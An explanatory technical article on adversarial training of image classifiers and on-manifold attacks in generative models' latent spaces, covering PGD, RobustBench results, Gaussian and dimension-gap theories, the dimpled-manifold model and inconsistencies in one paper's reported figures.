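# On-manifold attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers

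## Adversarial training, image manifolds and attacks in latent space

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image to cause an error, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount, and the classifier learns the correct label for the altered image. The trained classifier withstands many small pixel changes. Other changes that leave the image looking ordinary, such as a slightly different pose or a thicker pen stroke, can still cause errors. Researchers usually find such changes by searching the inputs of a generative model (a network that produces images) for those that yield images the classifier mislabels. They call this an on-manifold attack, after the hypothesis that natural images lie on a thin, curved region (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel arrays.

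### Pixel attacks and the L-infinity budget

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it, typically by a change that people do not notice. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, gives a standard illustration. The network VGG-19 labels a photograph a robin with 98.23% confidence. When each pixel is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, the network assigns another class, although the two photographs look the same.

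The limit in that example is an L-infinity budget. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an attack with budget ε may change every value in the image by up to ε. Digital images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and images of around 224 × 224 pixels, it is 4/255.

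Changes this small work because their effects add up over many pixel values. Let $L(f(x), y)$ be the classifier's loss on image $x$ with true label $y$ (high loss means a bad answer), and let $g$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. To first order, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest increase is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, reached with $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528, and the change to each one pushes the loss up.

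Taking that step once is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

The projection Π clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and inside the valid range. PGD-50 means fifty such steps. Although PGD stands for "projected gradient descent", the attack increases the loss. It can get stuck at a local maximum, so attackers often restart it from several random points. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses up to 40 steps from each of five starts. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore an upper estimate that a better attack can lower.

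PGD is a white-box attack because it uses the target model's gradients. An attacker without access to those gradients can create the adversarial image using a different model and then try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

### The training objective and how well it works

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017, as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

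$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights. For each batch of training images, a few steps of PGD against the current classifier approximate the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the images that PGD produced. The search has to be repeated for every batch, because images that fooled the classifier with earlier weights may not fool it with the current ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. The label $y_i$ stays fixed throughout, which assumes that no change within the budget turns a picture of one class into a picture of another.

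RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models' robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks: two forms of PGD with automatic step sizes, a third white-box attack, and one that uses only the model's outputs. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard uses the lower accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
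| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard training, no defence | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 rows come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of 2 April 2026, and the ImageNet rows come from the figures that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues listed in the *RobustBench* software package on 22 May 2026. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the top CIFAR-10 model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adding 300 million synthetic images to the training data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) reports a model with nearly the same robust accuracy (72.03%) and higher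 clean accuracy (95.13%).

ImageNet models can be more robust than the table shows. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion captioned web images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, but their model is not in the listing.

Such numbers can depend on the attack used to measure them. The second-ranked model on CIFAR-10 had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% under a version of PGD that works around the model's added filtering step.

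Papers on attacks often report an attack success rate instead, and the denominator varies. Guo and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples the attacker made, whereas Stutz and colleagues count only test images that the classifier got right before the attack. For the best CIFAR-10 model, the attack success rate is about 26% under the first convention, applied to the whole test set, and about 21% under the second.

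Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the RobustBench models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found a mean accuracy loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

These figures all concern one kind of change, and results differ for others, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy synthetic fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, and three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's types of corruption, and nobody had tuned the fog to defeat these networks. It is still a clear case of a visible, natural change on which pixel-level robustness reduced accuracy.

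### Image manifolds and the models that approximate them

Almost every array of pixel values looks like static. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) describes the manifold hypothesis as the idea that the rare arrays showing a recognisable object lie along a coherent geometric structure, and that the natural variations of one class, such as a cat turning its head, trace out a class manifold. A turning head has one degree of freedom, so photographs of it form a curve through pixel space, even though thousands of pixel values change. Adding changes in lighting, distance and background turns the curve into a surface of more dimensions, though still far fewer than the number of pixels.

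The tangent space at a point on such a surface is the set of directions in which one can move without leaving the surface, to first order. A change along those directions gives another plausible image, while a change across them is an off-manifold perturbation and usually looks like noise. Machine-learning papers use "manifold" loosely. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) say they mean only that natural images have a lower-dimensional representation, which may not satisfy the mathematical definition.

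The manifold of natural images has no known formula, so attackers approximate it with a generative model. The model's generator $G$, also called a decoder, turns a short code $z$ from a latent space into an image $G(z)$. The set of all its outputs is the approximate manifold. Three families of models do this in different ways.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. BigGAN, one widely used example, takes 128 random numbers and a vector specifying the class, and in one common version returns a 128 × 128 colour image with 49,152 pixel values. For a given class, its outputs therefore lie on a surface of at most 128 dimensions. GAN images are sharp, but the generator may miss whole regions of the real data, and there is no built-in way to find the input that produces a given image.

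A variational autoencoder (VAE) jointly trains an encoder to map each image to a latent code and a decoder to rebuild the image from that code. Training also keeps the codes as a whole close to a standard normal distribution. The decoded images tend to be blurry, so hybrids known as VAE-GANs add a GAN's discriminator to sharpen them.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise, and generate an image by starting from pure noise and denoising it over many steps. The picture of a thin surface fits these models less well, because the starting noise has as many numbers as the output and so its dimension does not confine the images to such a surface. The images end up near natural ones because the denoising steps lead there from almost any typical starting noise. Many diffusion models also run in the compressed code space of an autoencoder, which gives an attacker a second place to intervene.

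A generator captures the image manifold exactly only when the dataset consists of the generator's own outputs, in which case every image has a known latent code. With ordinary photographs, the generator only approximates the manifold, and a classifier's failure on $G(z)$ may be partly due to the generator's flaws.

### A latent-space attack, step by step

Suppose the attacker has a photograph $x$ with label $y$, a classifier $f$ and a generator $G$. The attack begins by finding a code for the photograph. With a VAE, the encoder supplies it directly. With a GAN, the attacker has to invert the generator by searching for the code whose output comes closest:

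$$z = \arg\min_{z'} \|G(z') - x\|_2$$

Lin and colleagues used a GAN called StyleGAN and replaced this plain pixel distance with the sum of a pixel distance and a learned measure of perceptual similarity. They searched over StyleGAN's intermediate codes, which are easier to invert than the original ones. The match is never perfect, so the classifier's prediction on $G(z)$ is worth checking before any attack. If it is already wrong, the reconstruction caused the error.

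Next comes the search. The attacker adds a change λ to the code and looks for the λ that raises the classifier's loss most, within a budget η on the largest change to any one entry of the code. Set beside the pixel attack, the objective looks almost the same:

$$\text{pixel attack:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x + \delta),\, y)$$

$$\text{latent attack:}\quad \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f(G(z + \lambda)),\, y)$$

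PGD solves the second problem in much the same way as the first, and the resulting attack is called OM-PGD. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to λ is $J^\top g$, where $g$ is the classifier's gradient at the generated image and $J$ is the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each entry of the code. The columns of $J$ span the tangent space of the generator's surface, so multiplying by $J^\top$ removes the component of $g$ orthogonal to that space, including the noise-like directions that ordinary PGD exploits.

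The pixel budget allows any faint pattern, while the latent budget allows strong changes but only those the generator can produce. If a thicker pen stroke turns a white background pixel black, that pixel has moved by the full range, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Neither set of images contains the other, so there is no immediate reason why training on the first should protect against the second, and Lin and colleagues found that standard adversarial training gives little protection against OM-PGD. On-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT) uses the latent objective in the training loop instead.

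Values of η can't be compared directly across generators. Stutz and colleagues used η = 0.3 with ten-dimensional codes and also kept every entry between −2 and 2, where most of a standard normal distribution lies. Lin and colleagues used η = 0.02 in StyleGAN's latent space, but the first attack was not necessarily fifteen times stronger. Even within one generator, a fixed η can change the image visibly at one code and hardly at all at another, because the generator's Jacobian varies across the latent space.

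When the search ends, the attacker decodes $z + \lambda$ into the image $G(z + \lambda)$ and checks that the classifier now gives a wrong answer and that the image still shows class $y$. Most of the difficulty is in the second check, since the first is trivial. To keep the class fixed, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that a search starting from a handwritten 5 could reach only images that the model of 5s can produce.

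Some attacks dispense with the starting photograph. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched BigGAN's inputs directly for images on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagree. For classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ and two different classes $A$ and $B$, they minimised

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

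which is low only when both classifiers are confident in their different answers. The search used no gradients. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 22 candidates at a time, kept adjusting its proposals towards the better ones, and ran for up to 500 rounds. With no original image there is no λ to limit, so Reznik and colleagues instead capped the length of the noise vector at 11.5, just above the typical length of about 11.3 for the noise on which BigGAN trained.

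Even so, the images do not necessarily look natural. One likely reason is that the search could also blend the two classes in BigGAN's class vector, whereas the generator had trained on one class at a time. Even from a typical noise vector, the generator can produce an image that differs from anything a camera would record. An image made without a norm limit is an unrestricted adversarial example if people see a clear class in it and the classifier gets that class wrong.

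In work on image manifolds, the latent space is almost always a generator's. Guo and colleagues use "latent-space attack" more broadly, to include changes to the internal representations of any network.

### Staying near the manifold without a generator

An attacker can also estimate the tangent space from the data and keep each step of PGD inside it. If the columns of a matrix $T$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the tangent space at $x$, the attack steps along $TT^\top g$, the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in the tangent space. Since the manifold curves, a straight step of length $s$ ends roughly $\kappa s^2/2$ away from it, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. To stay close to the manifold, the attack must either take short steps or move the image back afterwards.

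Mahler and colleagues developed one tool for computing tangent vectors to the image manifold and another for projecting new points back onto the class manifold. To compute the tangent vectors, they link training images in a graph according to how close they are, after rescaling distances to account for how densely the data cover each region. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from this graph act as smooth functions on the manifold, and the tangent vectors are computed from them. An advantage of this approach is that it works directly from the images, without a neural network. But it needs enough neighbouring images to reveal the local geometry, and these are hard to get when the photographs are varied.

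A cruder method restricts the change to the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, the few directions in pixel space along which images vary most. The attacker sets $\delta = V_k a$, where $V_k$ is the matrix of the top $k$ eigenvectors, and searches over the $k$ numbers in $a$. For natural images these directions are smooth, large-scale patterns of light and dark, so the method rules out fine noise. But it uses one flat subspace for the whole dataset, and many points in it are blurs that resemble no object. The method is easy to analyse, which makes it more useful for theory than for producing realistic images.

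### The strict definition, and the trouble with checking it

An attack that turns a 5 into a 6 has not fooled a classifier that answers "6". To exclude such cases, Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example in terms of the true distribution $p$ of images and labels. A changed image $\tilde{x}$ counts, for an original with label $y$, if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every other class } y'$$

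The true class must remain the most probable one, because a move in latent space can cross from one class to another even when λ is small. Under this definition, an on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image that could have appeared in the test set, and an ideal classifier would make no such mistakes.

The condition can at least be met when the manifold is known exactly. Stutz and colleagues built a dataset by applying random shifts, rotations and distortions to printed letters. The attacker changes only the transformation, so the class is known by construction, provided that no other letter could have produced nearly the same image.

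A learned generator removes that assurance. By Bayes' rule, the condition requires $p(\tilde{x} \mid y)\,p(y)$ to be larger than the same product for every other class. A GAN generates images but doesn't give their probabilities, so these products can't be compared. Even if a generator trained only on 5s can produce $\tilde{x}$, a generator trained on 6s might produce it more often. If the generator has drifted off the true manifold, $p(\tilde{x})$ is zero and $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is undefined. Learned generators do drift in this way. Stutz and colleagues point to a misshapen "A" from one of their learned models, and to faces whose quality is clearly limited by their VAE-GANs. A single generator for all classes, such as the StyleGAN that Lin and colleagues used, lacks even the per-class restriction, so preserving the label depends on η being small enough.

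A second classifier could estimate the missing probabilities, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes on the images in dispute. For photographs, researchers usually ask people which class they see instead. Their answers measure how an image looks to them, which may not match how often similar images carry each label in the data.

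## Mathematical models of what pixel-space training leaves uncovered

Suppose adversarial training worked perfectly and produced a classifier that answered correctly everywhere within the pixel budget. A latent-space attack could still fool it, but only with images outside that budget. For a photograph $x$ with latent code $z$, the pixel attacker and the latent attacker choose from these two sets:

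$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad M_\eta(z) = \{G(z+\lambda) : \|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta\}$$

The perfect classifier correctly classifies every image in the overlap of $M_\eta(z)$ and the pixel ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$, including those that nobody searched for during training. It may also correctly classify images in $M_\eta(z)$ outside the ball, since networks generalise beyond their training data, but showing this requires an experiment or further assumptions.

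The size of the overlap depends on the generator. For small λ the generated image is roughly $G(z) + J\lambda$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian, so pixel value $i$ changes by at most $\eta\sum_j |J_{ij}|$. If the generator reproduces the photograph exactly, the whole latent set fits inside the pixel ball when

$$\eta\, C \le \varepsilon, \qquad C = \max_i \sum_j |J_{ij}|$$

A single pixel value can break this condition, and moving a sharp edge easily does. If a vertical boundary between black and white in a 32 × 32 colour image moves sideways by one pixel, only 96 of the 3,072 values change, but each changes by the full range, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. The L2 length of this change is about 9.8, while no change inside the pixel ball is longer than 1.74. A soft edge can move slightly further within the budget, by about a third of a pixel if the brightness rises evenly over ten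 pixels.

The constant $C$ also limits the damage a latent attack can do. If $g$ is the classifier's gradient, then to first order a pixel attack raises the loss by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, and a latent attack raises it by at most $\eta\|J^\top g\|_1$, which never exceeds $\eta C\|g\|_1$. Adversarial training keeps $\|g\|_1$ small, so it also gives some protection against latent attacks, but the guarantee is weaker by a factor of $\eta C/\varepsilon$, which is 32 for the sharp edge. How close a real classifier comes to this worst case depends on which directions it relies on, and training changes those directions.

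### A Gaussian model of the attack

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, are equally likely, and the data for class $y$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_*$ and covariance $\Sigma_*$. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma_*$ are the directions in which the data vary independently, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances in those directions. Directions with large variance represent directions along the manifold, and those with small variance represent directions across it, where the variance would be zero if the data lay exactly on the manifold.

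Multiplying each point by its label turns the two classes into a single Gaussian cloud. The learner fits a mean μ and a covariance Σ to this cloud by minimising the negative log-likelihood

$$\ell(x;\mu,\Sigma) = \tfrac12\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \text{constant}$$

and then classifies a new point by the sign of $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. In the adversarial version, an attacker first moves each point to raise ℓ and the learner fits the moved points. The budget here is an L2 length. To solve the problem, Xiao and colleagues replace the budget with a price: the attacker maximises the loss minus $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, where Δ is the move, so a large $L$ means a weak attack.

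Consider a point that deviates from the mean by $v_i$ in direction $i$, and suppose the learner has fitted the true variances. The attacker keeps moving until the extra loss from another small step equals its price, $(v_i + \Delta_i)/\lambda_i = L\Delta_i$, which gives

$$\Delta_i = \frac{v_i}{L\lambda_i - 1} \qquad (L\lambda_i > 1)$$

The loss measures distance in standard deviations, so a step of a given length raises it more in a low-variance direction than in a high-variance one. With $L = 50$ and variances of 4 along the manifold and 0.04 across it, the attacker increases a deviation along the manifold by 0.5% and doubles one across it.

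The excess risk, the average increase in the loss, is the sum over directions of

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i-1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

In the same example, this is 0.005 along the manifold and 1.5 across it, about 300 times as large. As $L\lambda_i$ falls towards 1, the term grows without limit, and at zero variance any step off the manifold has infinite loss. An attacker with a fixed L2 budget therefore uses nearly all of it on narrow directions.

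A latent attacker spends it differently. The generator in this model is linear, and it stretches each latent coordinate by the standard deviation of the matching direction, so one unit of latent change is one standard deviation everywhere. If the data lie exactly in a $q$-dimensional subspace, the attack stretches every deviation by the same factor, and the excess risk is

$$\frac q2\left[\left(\frac{L}{L-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

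This grows with the number of manifold dimensions and does not depend on the variances. Xiao and colleagues state its size as of order $q/L^2$, but for large $L$ their formula falls only like $q/L$, and their upper bound for attacks with an L2 budget contains the same error. Their argument still holds after the correction. Moves along the manifold can raise the loss substantially, but an attacker limited by L2 length will mostly use narrow directions instead because they raise the loss more per unit of length.

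### What robust fitting does to the classifier

The next step is to let the learner respond. To get a formula, Xiao and colleagues swap the expectation and the maximum: the attacker commits to one linear rule for moving all points, with a budget that holds on average, instead of choosing the worst move for each point separately. Robust fitting then replaces each true variance $\lambda_i$ with a fitted variance $s_i$, where

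$$\sqrt{s_i} = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\lambda_i+\tfrac4L}\right)$$

The fitted mean stays correct. The fitted variance grows in every direction, but by a much larger factor in directions where it was small, because the attacker has moved the points mostly in those directions.

The following two-dimensional example does not come from the paper. The true variances are again 4 and 0.04, and the mean is (1, 0.2). The "flip steps" are the distances from the mean, measured in one direction only, at which the classifier's prediction changes. The attack length is the root-mean-square length of the moves at equilibrium.

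| Fit | Attack length | Variance along | Variance across | Flip step along | Flip step across | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 4 | 0.04 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 86.8% |
| Robust, $L = 50$ | 0.07 | 4.04 | 0.075 | 3.16 | 0.29 | 85.9% |
| Robust, $L = 1$ | 1.0 | 5.83 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 72.3% |

The strong version of robust fitting makes the classifier five times harder to flip across the manifold and about four times easier to flip along it. Its overall L2 robustness, measured as the shortest distance from the mean to the decision boundary, still rises from 0.25 to 0.86. Reporting only this distance would hide the loss of robustness along the manifold.

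The particular numbers depend on the chosen mean, but the direction of the effect does not. Writing direction 1 for along and 2 for across, the flip step along the manifold is

$$\mu_1 + \frac{\mu_2^2}{\mu_1}\cdot\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Robust fitting always lowers the ratio $s_1/s_2$, here from 100 to 4.8, so the flip step always shrinks unless $\mu_2 = 0$. When $\mu_2 = 0$, the direction across the manifold carries no information about the class, and the flip step stays at $\mu_1$ regardless of training. The harm along the manifold therefore comes from giving less weight to useful evidence across it. The classification then depends more on position along the manifold, so a shorter move is enough to change it.

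These new errors meet the strict definition of an on-manifold adversarial example. The probability of the correct class is 92% at the mean and still 87% after the move of 1.19 along the manifold, yet the robust classifier changes its prediction. The ordinary fit doesn't make these errors because it is the ideal classifier for this data.

The same fact exposes a weakness in the model. When a step of 0.25 across the manifold flips the ordinary classifier's prediction, the other class has become more probable, so the robust learner is defending against changes that alter the true label. People looking at an adversarial photograph, however, still see the original class. The closest real counterpart to the narrow direction would be a faint statistical pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but that people don't notice or use.

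Xiao and colleagues describe adversarial training as ignoring on-manifold examples. This is accurate for the attacker used during training, but the trained classifier relies on the manifold directions more than before. In the illustration, its weights change from (0.25, 5) to (0.17, 0.16), which reduces the angle between the gradient and the manifold from 87° to 44°. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* describes the same pattern in networks, where robust training aligns gradients with a small set of principal variations in the data. It also shows that aligning gradients in this way improves robustness to gradient-based attacks. This alignment helps pixel robustness but does not guarantee robustness to large moves along those same principal variations.

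The model predicts the effects of on-manifold training much less accurately. When the data lie exactly in a subspace, training against the latent attack multiplies every variance in that subspace by the same factor, $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1L + \sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac1L}$. This leaves the sign of $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ unchanged at every point, so the classifier's decisions do not change. Yet in the same paper's experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, networks trained on latent attacks resist them far better than ordinary networks do.

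One reason for the mismatch is that the learner fits a density instead of training a classifier on labels. The attacker also tries only to make points look unlikely, so it pushes each one further from its own class mean, which for half the points is away from the decision boundary. A linear classifier trained on labels would still face a related pressure, because an L2 attack of size ε reduces its margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and the largest weights in $w$ are often those on narrow directions. Under an L-infinity budget, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which also depends on how each direction spreads over individual pixels, and the Gaussian model does not specify this.

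Xiao and colleagues looked for the predicted changes in variance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by attacking trained networks and computing the eigenvalues of the attacked images. As predicted, pixel attacks on adversarially trained networks raised the smallest eigenvalues, and latent attacks on networks trained against them raised the largest. The pixel-attack result is weak evidence for the formulas, because almost any noise-like change would produce it. Random noise of ±8/255 adds about 0.001 to the variance of every pixel and so to every eigenvalue, which is noticeable only in the small ones.

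### Eigenvector attacks on CIFAR-10

A more direct test gives two attacks the same L2 limit but restricts them to different directions. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues ran PGD along either the top covariance eigenvectors of each class, a rough stand-in for the manifold, or the bottom ones. Because the limit is the same, a difference between the attacks can't come from one making larger changes.

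Attacks on a normally trained network reduced its accuracy to 12% when restricted to the top 500 of the 3,072 directions, to 22% when restricted to the bottom 500, and to 5.27% when unrestricted. The greater damage from the top directions fits poorly with the Gaussian model, in which a normally trained classifier is most fragile in the narrowest directions. Adversarial training also can't be the original cause of the weakness to top-eigenvector attacks, since the normally trained network already had it.

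*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* offers a newer theory of why real networks might depart from the Gaussian fit. Gradient descent makes slow progress in directions where the data vary little, so training can stop before the network has learned the subtle features found there. If the classes overlap along the manifold, robustness depends on those features, and a network that has not learned them remains vulnerable. The classes overlap in this way in the Gaussian illustration, where the coordinate along the manifold alone gives 69% accuracy and adding the narrow coordinate raises it to 87%. In this account, a robust classifier needs low-variance features, whereas robust fitting in the Gaussian model gives them less weight. The two are compatible if the features would help against small attacks but a strong enough attack can overwrite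 them.

Xiao and colleagues report contradictory results for the adversarially trained network, which they trained against L2 changes of up to 0.5 and then attacked in 1,000 directions at a time. In the text, they give its accuracy as 58.74% under the bottom-eigenvector attack and 66.43% under the top-eigenvector attack, which would mean the network is more vulnerable in the bottom directions. But they state the opposite in the heading above those numbers and in the conclusion they draw from them, so they probably swapped the two labels in the text.

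Both accuracies are also lower than the 73.22% reported under an unrestricted attack on the same network, and swapping the labels doesn't fix this. Every change available in a subspace is also available to the unrestricted attacker, so at an equal budget a well-run unrestricted attack must reduce accuracy at least as much. Either the subspace attacks had a larger budget, which the paper does not state, or the unrestricted attack was poorly run, or one of the numbers is wrong.

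The clean accuracies also look swapped. The text gives 92.14% for standard training and 95.71% for adversarial training, but adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, and in the same paper it lowers CIFAR-100 accuracy from 80.34% to 67.18%. The appendix supports this reading, because it lists the 96.17% reached by training on changes in the top 100 directions as an improvement over standard training. A gain of half a point over 95.71% is more plausible than a gain of four points over 92.14%. The caption to the plots is inconsistent with the text too, since it describes both CIFAR-100 panels as showing standard-trained networks, while the text treats one of them as adversarially trained.

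The appendix also has an experiment that could have tested the theory well, but the paper reports two very different baselines and doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training restricted to the bottom 3,000 directions gave 42.89% robust accuracy. The main text reports 43.92% for full adversarial training, while the appendix reports 24.60% for standard adversarial training. The main-text baseline would suggest that leaving out the 72 widest directions barely reduces robust accuracy, as one would expect if the attacker rarely uses them.

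If the labels are indeed swapped, the adversarially trained network is more vulnerable to changes in high-variance directions than to equally large changes in low-variance ones. This result would be useful because the changes fit within an ordinary norm budget, but given these inconsistencies it is better treated as a hypothesis to retest. A subspace of 500 or 1,000 dimensions is also a loose approximation of the manifold, since estimates of the local dimension of CIFAR-10 range from about 9 to 32.

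### Counting the dimensions off the manifold

Those estimates come from *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024), which explains ordinary adversarial examples by the number of directions that lead off the manifold. In its setting, the data form $k$ clusters. Each point combines a $d$-dimensional signal, embedded without distortion in $D$-dimensional space, with a little noise and a small random offset shared by its cluster.

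The shared offset creates the weakness. All points in a cluster have the same offset and the same label, so a network can use the offset much like an extra bias term. Haldar and colleagues analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained normally until it converges. Its weights are then weighted sums of the training points, and part of each weight vector points off the manifold, along the offsets. On clean data, that part's contribution is almost constant and does no harm, but an attacker can change that contribution without changing the signal.

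The paper proves that, with high probability, a change of bounded size across the manifold is enough to fool the network, and that the bound depends on the gap $D - d$. If the variance of each offset coordinate is of order $d/D$, which the paper's assumptions allow, the L2 bound levels off as $D$ grows. The L-infinity bound falls roughly like $\sqrt{d\log D/D}$, because the attacker can divide the same total change among more coordinates. The corresponding L-infinity bound for changes along the manifold does not shrink to zero. All of these bounds are upper limits on the size of the smallest successful attack, so the network is at least this fragile.

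Experiments by Haldar and colleagues fit the theory. They added plain grey borders to MNIST digits, which added pixels but no information, and the trained networks became easier to fool as the borders grew wider. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320. The estimated dimension of the data hardly changed, but the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. Changing the resolution affects more than the dimension gap, so the border experiment is the better test of the theory.

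All of this concerns normally trained networks. Haldar and colleagues offer only an informal argument about adversarial training. They argue that an ε-ball around the data fills all $D$ dimensions, so training on the attacked images removes the gap and the off-manifold attacks with it. This dimension count treats a layer 8/255 thick as if it were as wide as the manifold is long, and the theorem does not cover that case. Even if the argument holds, it implies protection only against off-manifold attacks.

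Their use of "on-manifold" also differs from the strict definition. They expect a successful attack along the manifold to cross the true class boundary too, so that a person would also change their answer. The theory assumes that the classifier has learned the correct boundary within the manifold, but strict on-manifold adversarial examples exist only where it has not.

### Dimples in the decision boundary

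*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) makes a prediction about adversarially trained networks. The paper's model can be pictured with the image manifold as a flat sheet inside a three-dimensional box, with patches of cats and patches of guacamole on it. In the paper's simulations, the decision boundary settles almost flat against the sheet early in training, rather than cutting through it like a wall between the patches, as one might expect. The boundary then develops shallow dimples that pass below the patches of one class and above those of the other. Every image is therefore a short vertical distance from the boundary, and its nearest adversarial example is straight up or down, off the manifold.

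In this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples. The attacked copies of an image lie slightly above or below the manifold, so the boundary must move further away to classify them correctly. The distance to the boundary perpendicular to the manifold grows, while the distance along it "does not change much". The model also explains why attacks on robust networks often contain recognisable features of the target class. Because the perpendicular distance is longer, a larger share of the gradient lies along the manifold.

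The dimpled model's prediction is close to that of the Gaussian model with $\mu_2 = 0$, where the flip step along the manifold stays fixed. The two models disagree when directions off the manifold carry evidence about the class, because the Gaussian model then predicts that the classifier will lose robustness along the manifold and the dimpled model does not. Neither model predicts that robustness along the manifold will improve.

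The claim about adversarial training rests on an argument and a low-dimensional simulation. In the simulation, a two-layer network learned two-dimensional data in a three-dimensional space, and its dimples visibly deepened. The main measurements on images used normally trained networks and L2 attacks. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder's tangent space and restricted PGD to directions either in that space or perpendicular to it.

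| Dataset | On-manifold distance, relative to ordinary PGD | Off-manifold distance, relative to ordinary PGD | Length ratio of attack | Length ratio of random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 364% | 103% | 3.68 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 623% | 101% | 5.59 | 4.89 |
| ImageNet | 570% | 102% | 5.5 | 6.48 |

In these measurements, restricting an attack to directions off the manifold barely lengthens it, while restricting it to the manifold makes it four to six times longer. The length ratio is the length of an ordinary attack divided by the length of its on-manifold part, so a high value means the attack is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A random vector also has a high ratio, because most dimensions lie off the manifold. Only on CIFAR-10 was the attack more perpendicular than a random vector. The networks are more vulnerable off the manifold largely because so many more dimensions lie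 there, which supports the dimension-counting explanation at least as well as the dimple explanation.

These results also seem to conflict with the eigenvector attacks, where the top directions were more dangerous for a normal network. Much of the conflict comes from the size of the subspaces. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues allowed 128 on-manifold dimensions and left the other 2,944 to the off-manifold attacker, who had the advantage of 23 times as many directions. Xiao and colleagues gave both sides 500. The studies also differ in which directions they count as on the manifold, since an autoencoder's tangent space changes from image to image and the eigenvectors stay the same for a whole class.

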